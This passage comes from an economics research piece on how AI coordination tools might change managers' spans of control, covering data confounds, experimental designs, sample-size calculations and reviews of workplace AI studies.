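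Real exposure groups mix managers in this way. In the payroll data, first-line production supervisors are in the third of the five groups, which puts them in the comparison half of the two-by-two table. Marketing and sales managers are in the fourth group, which counts as exposed.

Studying only managers does not solve the problem. Suppose the number of managers in an occupation falls by 2% for each standard deviation of their own exposure and by 6% for each standard deviation of their subordinates' exposure. A regression that includes only the managers' own scores gives

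measured effect = own effect + subordinates' effect × d

where d is how much the subordinates' exposure rises, on average, when the managers' own exposure rises by one standard deviation. If managers with exposed jobs tend to lead people with exposed jobs and d is 0.5, the result is −2 − 3 = −5%. If d is −0.5, the result is −2 + 3 = +1%, although both effects are negative. A researcher can't calculate d from O*NET, which has no reporting lines.

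Older workers are not a clean comparison group either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use them as a check because a shock to exposed occupations in general should affect experienced workers too. But some experienced workers manage the young ones, so the absence of an effect on older workers could hide a change in the hierarchy. For example, a firm might have 100 managers, each with a team of eight that includes two workers under 26. If the number of young workers falls by 19%, the teams shrink from 800 people to 762, and the firm needs only about 95 managers at a span of eight. If it keeps all 100, employment among older workers does not change, but the average span narrows to 7.6.

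The estimates for young workers also include few managers, since most people need some years of experience before they lead a team. In Dominski and colleagues' breakdown, management occupations pull the estimate for workers under 30 towards zero. Exposure in these occupations rose more than average, but the number of young people in them did not fall more than the regression predicted. This shows that firms were still filling junior management posts, but it doesn't show how many people those managers lead.

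### Headcounts without spans

Even a perfect estimate of the number of managers would not show whether spans of control had changed, because that number also depends on the mix of industries. Suppose offices employ 1,000 workers with a span of 5 workers per manager, and restaurants employ 1,000 with a span of 10. Together they need 300 managers, or one for every 6.7 workers. If 200 jobs move from offices to restaurants, they need only 280 managers, or one for every 7.1 workers. A researcher who had only occupation totals would find 7% fewer managers and a wider average span, although the span in each industry is unchanged.

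Offices are more exposed to AI than restaurants, so if office employment shrinks for any reason, the decline will correlate with exposure scores and look like an effect of AI on management.

Job titles cause errors in the other direction. ADP assigns occupations from job titles, and titles are missing for about 30% of its sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill the gaps where they can from the same worker's other records. A senior engineer who leads six people counts as an engineer, and an account manager who leads nobody may count as a manager. If a firm removes a layer of management and its former team leaders keep their titles, the headcount in their occupation stays the same. The payroll data also don't show firm names, so researchers can't match them to records of which firms bought a scheduling agent or a project tool.

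## Designs that could isolate the coordination effect

To isolate the effect of a coordination tool, a researcher needs to know which managers have the tool and which comparable managers don't. The effect on a manager's span of control is the number of people the manager leads with the tool, minus the number the same manager would have led without it. Nobody can observe both numbers for one manager, so studies estimate an average effect by comparing two similar groups. With managers' records from before and after adoption, the regression is

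span after = b0 + b1 × tool + b2 × skill + b3 × (tool × skill) + b4 × span before + error

"Tool" is 1 for managers who have the tool and 0 for the rest. Skill is measured in standard deviations from the average, using a test or track record that predates the tool. The effect for a manager of average skill is then b1, and b3 is how much larger the effect is for a manager one standard deviation better. Farach assumes that better managers never gain less from AI, but the regression should allow b3 to be negative.

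Spans change slowly because a firm has to hire, dismiss or move people. The span in Farach's model is the largest team a manager could lead, and the actual team may be smaller. A study should therefore also measure the hours a manager spends on each subordinate, which can fall within weeks even if the team never grows.

### Experiments on individual workers

Most workplace experiments give an AI tool to randomly chosen individuals. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes one in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to some of its 5,940 new customer service agents for four weeks. This design is good for measuring how the assistant changes an agent's work, but it can miss changes in a supervisor's work. Suppose a supervisor leads ten of these agents, five with the assistant, and the assistant halves the number of questions those five ask. The supervisor's load falls by a quarter, but comparing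 the two groups of agents can't reveal this because they share a supervisor, who leads ten people throughout. Alibaba also gave the assistant to everyone the day after the experiment ended, which left no comparison group for any later reorganization.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a second Alibaba experiment, with 647 workers over 17 days, in which the treated workers supervised chats that an AI system handled. This is closer to managing, but they supervised software, and people may need a different kind of attention.

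*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. This suggests that AI can replace some of the benefits of a colleague, but the work lasted one day and nobody managed anyone else.

### Programmers who did less project management

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) measured coordination work directly in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes programmers' code. GitHub, where most open-source software is developed, used a secret internal ranking to choose top projects and gave Copilot free to their maintainers, who run the projects and decide which contributions to accept. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares maintainers just inside and just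 outside the cut-off. These two groups should be similar, so a jump in behaviour at the cut-off is evidence of Copilot's effect.

The data cover 50,032 developers over two years. Coding made up 5.4 percentage points more of recorded activity for developers just inside the cut-off. Project management, such as handling reported problems and reviewing other people's contributions, made up 10 points less, a 25% fall. These developers also worked with about 17 fewer people, from a base of 22. The shifts were larger for developers who ranked lower on rough measures of ability, such as number of followers.

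These effects are too large to come only from the developers who used the tool. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by about 6 points, from 10% to 16%. If Copilot affected only its users, the share of project management would have to fall by 10 / 0.0614 = 163 points for each additional user, and a share can't fall by more than 100 points. Some of the excess could come from colleagues, since all maintainers of a project become eligible together and may send one another fewer requests. The projects on either side of the cut-off may also differ in other ways. Hoffmann and colleagues compared projects within 100 ranks of the cut-off, which is only about 200 projects if each has its own rank, however many developers work on them. They found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and other methods gave similar results, but the size of the effect remains doubtful.

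Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025) goes further and reports that they expect firms to need fewer middle managers. Their study has no data on reporting lines, and a maintainer who reviews a stranger's code does not manage that person. It shows that people may do less coordination when they can solve more problems alone, which bears on how much coordination subordinates need from a manager.

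### Less email but no fewer meetings

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product that adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. Each of 66 large firms recruited workers and randomly gave licences to about half of them. The experiment covered 7,137 workers for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded how they spent their time.

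| Hours per week | Before | Effect of getting a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

Regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The effects of a licence and of regular use on email differ because many workers with a licence rarely used Copilot. The ratio of the two effects, 1.29 / 3.56, implies that getting a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users.

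Copilot's most common use was in meetings, yet meeting time did not fall. One possible explanation is that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests instead that better summaries make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them. Dillon and colleagues found little change in the kinds of meetings workers attended, which fits the first explanation better.

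The experiment could hardly have detected a change that needed coworkers to agree. For the median treated worker, only 11.9% of close coworkers had licences, and even in the group with more licensed coworkers the average was 37%. Suppose a team can cancel its status meeting only if a worker's seven closest colleagues all have licences. If each has a 37% chance of having one, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is about 0.1%.

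A different study could have assigned the same licences to whole teams. Each firm agreed to assign at least 50 licences at random, enough for five teams of a manager and eight subordinates, or 330 teams across the 66 firms.

### Directing an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 people at random with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements in a shared workspace. People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per person, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. The human-AI pairs wrote better text but chose worse images.

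People with AI partners also sent 56% more messages, but they produced more ads, so each person's messages work out to about six per ad in both groups. On this measure, directing the AI took as much communication per ad as working with a person, though less of it was social. Newer agents may need fewer instructions. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI itself contributed. It also can't show how quickly a manager's attention runs out as a team grows, because the partners were equals with one shared task.

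### Randomizing whole teams or departments

Since coordination involves several people, a study can assign the tool to whole teams at random. This estimates the total effect when everyone on a team has the tool, but changes in reporting lines between teams can distort the estimate. Suppose two managers each lead eight people, and the one with the tool takes over one of the other's subordinates, so their spans become 9 and 7. The comparison shows an effect of two subordinates, although the two managers still lead 16 people in total.

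A firm's average span is its number of workers divided by its number of managers, so it can rise only if the firm hires workers or loses managers. Researchers can avoid false effects by randomizing departments that rarely exchange staff and measuring workers per manager in each. If a department with 80 workers and 10 managers lost one manager, its span would rise from 8 to 8.9. A study that follows only individual managers would lose that person from its data, so researchers should count posts as well as people.

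A firm may also introduce new rules along with the tool. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and varied only the instructions for using it. Pairs who had to follow a protocol for using the AI together produced fewer and worse documents than people who used it as they liked. If a firm cancels status meetings on the day it installs an agent, an experiment estimates the combined effect of both changes. Adding a third group of departments that cancels meetings without installing the agent would separate the two effects.

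### Staggered rollouts

Firms often prefer a staggered rollout, in which every department gets the tool but at different times. If a lottery sets the order, departments still waiting show what would have happened without the tool.

Comparing new adopters with departments that already have the tool can give the wrong estimate. Suppose spans rise by one subordinate in each of the two years after adoption, and department A adopts in year 1 and department B in year 2. In year 1, A gains one subordinate and B none, so the estimate is correct. In year 2, both gain one, so using A as the comparison for B gives an effect of zero. The second-year effect on A can't be estimated either, because no department is still without the tool. Dillon and colleagues avoided both problems in their six-month experiment by comparing treated workers with randomly chosen workers at the same firm who still had no licence.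 To measure the effect on spans, the comparison group would have to go without the tool for as long as a reorganization takes, probably a year or more.

Departments may also react before they get the tool. If one leaves a management post vacant because it expects the tool in spring, its span of control widens early and the estimated effect shrinks.

If executives choose which departments get the tool first, they may start with those already losing managers. The estimated effect of the tool would then include increases in managers' spans of control that were already under way.

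### Eligibility cut-offs

When a firm won't randomize, an eligibility cutoff may work almost as well. For example, a software vendor might offer free licences only to departments with at least 50 employees. Comparing departments of 48 or 49 employees with those of 50 or 51 would estimate the effect for departments of about that size, but not for those of 20 or 200.

The design fails if managers can move across the cut-off or if something else changes at it. A department of 50 might also be entitled to a deputy manager, which would lower its average span even without the tool. Team size is a poor eligibility rule. If managers need eight subordinates to qualify, some will keep an eighth person to get the tool, and their larger teams will look like an effect of the tool. The GitHub study also shows that a cut-off is of limited use when few of the people who qualify take up the offer.

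### Managers only, subordinates only, both or neither

None of these designs shows whether the gain comes from managers handling questions faster or from subordinates asking fewer. To separate the two, researchers can randomize whether each team's managers, its subordinates, both or neither get AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* used a similar two-by-two design, varying whether people had AI and whether they worked alone or in a team.

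The help desk described earlier illustrates what to expect. Without either tool, the manager spends 5 hours a week on each of eight people. The manager's tool cuts the time per question by 20%, and the subordinates' assistant removes 40% of their questions.

| Who has the tool | Manager's hours per subordinate | Possible span |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Managers only | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Subordinates only | 3.0 | 13.3 |
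| Both | 2.4 | 16.7 |

Each of the two tools cuts the time per subordinate by the same percentage with or without the other, but they seem to interact when their effects are measured in hours or spans. Separately they save 1 and 2 hours, but together they save 2.6 instead of 3, so they seem to interfere with each other. Separately they add 2 and 5.3 people to the span, but together they add 8.7 instead of 7.3, so they seem to reinforce each other. A study should therefore test the combination on the logarithm of hours or spans, where these two tools would show no interaction.

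In the closest existing experiment, *How Do Organizations Learn?*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma randomly varied whether senior or junior staff at the World Bank received research findings on generative AI. The findings spread further when senior staff received them. The experiment shows that researchers can assign a treatment by rank within a real organization. It also suggests a risk of spillover, since managers who like their new tool may persuade their teams to get something similar.

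Managers may also refuse to use the tool. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed short videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Evidence that AI displaces workers lowered managers' intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If a firm announces the trial as a way to cut management posts, managers could therefore make little use of the tool in the two groups where they have it.

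Some products don't allow all four groups. An agent that writes status reports from the team's project files needs access to the subordinates' work, so in the managers-only group, subordinates would still have to supply data but couldn't use the agent.

A laboratory version would be easier to run. *Pairit* (2026) describes the platform behind Ju and Aral's experiment. The platform lets researchers vary who takes part, what the AI does and when it intervenes. They could randomly give AI assistants to leaders, followers or both and measure the leader's time per follower, but they could not test whether a firm would change its reporting lines.

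### How many managers a study needs

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

managers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If spans of control have a standard deviation of 4 and the study should detect a change of one subordinate, it needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 251 managers in each group.

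| Change to the basic case | Managers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Control for earlier spans, with a correlation of 0.8 | 90 |
| Randomize departments of ten managers | 480 |
| Only 36% of managers take up the tool | 1,900 |
| Detect a difference of one subordinate between more and less skilled managers | 1,000 |
| The same, with a skill score that is 75% reliable | 1,340 |

Earlier spans help because they account for much of the variation between managers. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance unexplained.

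Because managers in the same department resemble one another, randomizing departments multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of managers per department and r is the share of the variation in spans that lies between departments. With ten managers per department and r at 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 48 departments. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on AI and creative work, recruited 450 students but assigned them in 150 teams to five conditions. With 30 teams per condition, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or more. For spans with a standard deviation of 4, that is about three subordinates.

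Low take-up increases the required sample even more. If the tool adds one subordinate for managers who use it but only 36% do, the average effect in the group is 0.36 subordinates, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / 0.36², or nearly eight. The 330 teams that Dillon and colleagues' licences could have equipped would be enough for the basic case but far too few at that rate of use. Choosing firms that will train their managers may therefore help a study more than adding firms.

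The comparison by skill needs four times as many managers because it subtracts one estimated effect from another, and each comes from only half of the sample. Errors in the skill score increase the required number further. A study with 250 managers per group could therefore show that a tool widens spans but provide little evidence about skill complementarity. Researchers should decide in advance whether they can recruit enough managers to answer both questions.

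### The records to collect

A firm taking part would need to supply:

- monthly records of who reports to whom, including vacant and abolished management posts;
- logs of how much managers and subordinates use the tool;
- managers' hours per subordinate, from calendars or time diaries, with routine coordination separate from consequential decisions;
- skill scores from before adoption;
- the difficulty of each team's work, and how its decisions turned out.

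Farach asks for the last item because firms may give harder work to better managers, which would make those managers' spans look too narrow. Outcomes also matter because a manager can lead more people by paying less attention to each.

Researchers need to classify the consequential decisions before they look at any spans. They could include any decision that would take more than a month, or cost more than a set amount, to reverse. Dismissing someone would qualify, but choosing between two draft layouts that a team could test would not. If researchers classify decisions afterwards, they may be tempted to label as consequential whatever the tool failed to speed up, and the residual floor would exist by definition.

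Suppose the classification is fixed and a manager spends 4 hours a week per subordinate on routine coordination and 1 hour on consequential decisions. If heavy use of the tool cuts routine coordination to 1 hour and then to half an hour, but the decisions still take 1 hour, the data are consistent with a floor on the time each subordinate requires. If decision time also falls to half an hour, the floor is lower than it first appeared.

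The researcher should also check whether the time spent on the decisions grows with team size. If they take 8 hours a week in total whether the team has eight people or twelve, they are a fixed duty. In Farach's model, such a duty uses up the manager's time but can't by itself set an upper limit on spans as coordination takes less time.

### Where O*NET scores still help

O*NET scores can't replace any of these records, but they can help researchers choose where to run the trial. By the earlier estimate, exposed coordination makes up 45% of project managers' tasks and 26% of general managers', so researchers who need a large effect in a pilot should start with project managers, if those managers have direct reports.

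Researchers can also use the scores to make the groups more alike. They can sort departments into strata by their managers' occupation and exposed coordination, then randomize within each stratum so that no group gets most of the project managers by chance.

The trial would also test the index. Suppose the tool saves 0.9 hours per subordinate among project managers and 0.5 among general managers. A straight line between the two predicts a saving of about 0.7 hours in an occupation with a score of 0.35, and combining such predictions with employment figures could give a national estimate. If the saving doesn't rise with the score, there is no basis for that extrapolation.

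Even a good fit across occupations would miss differences between firms. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm accounted for 26% of the variation in use, and the industry for less than 5%. The firms had also volunteered, so researchers who make a national estimate from a few such trials should report how much it changes when they leave out each firm in turn.
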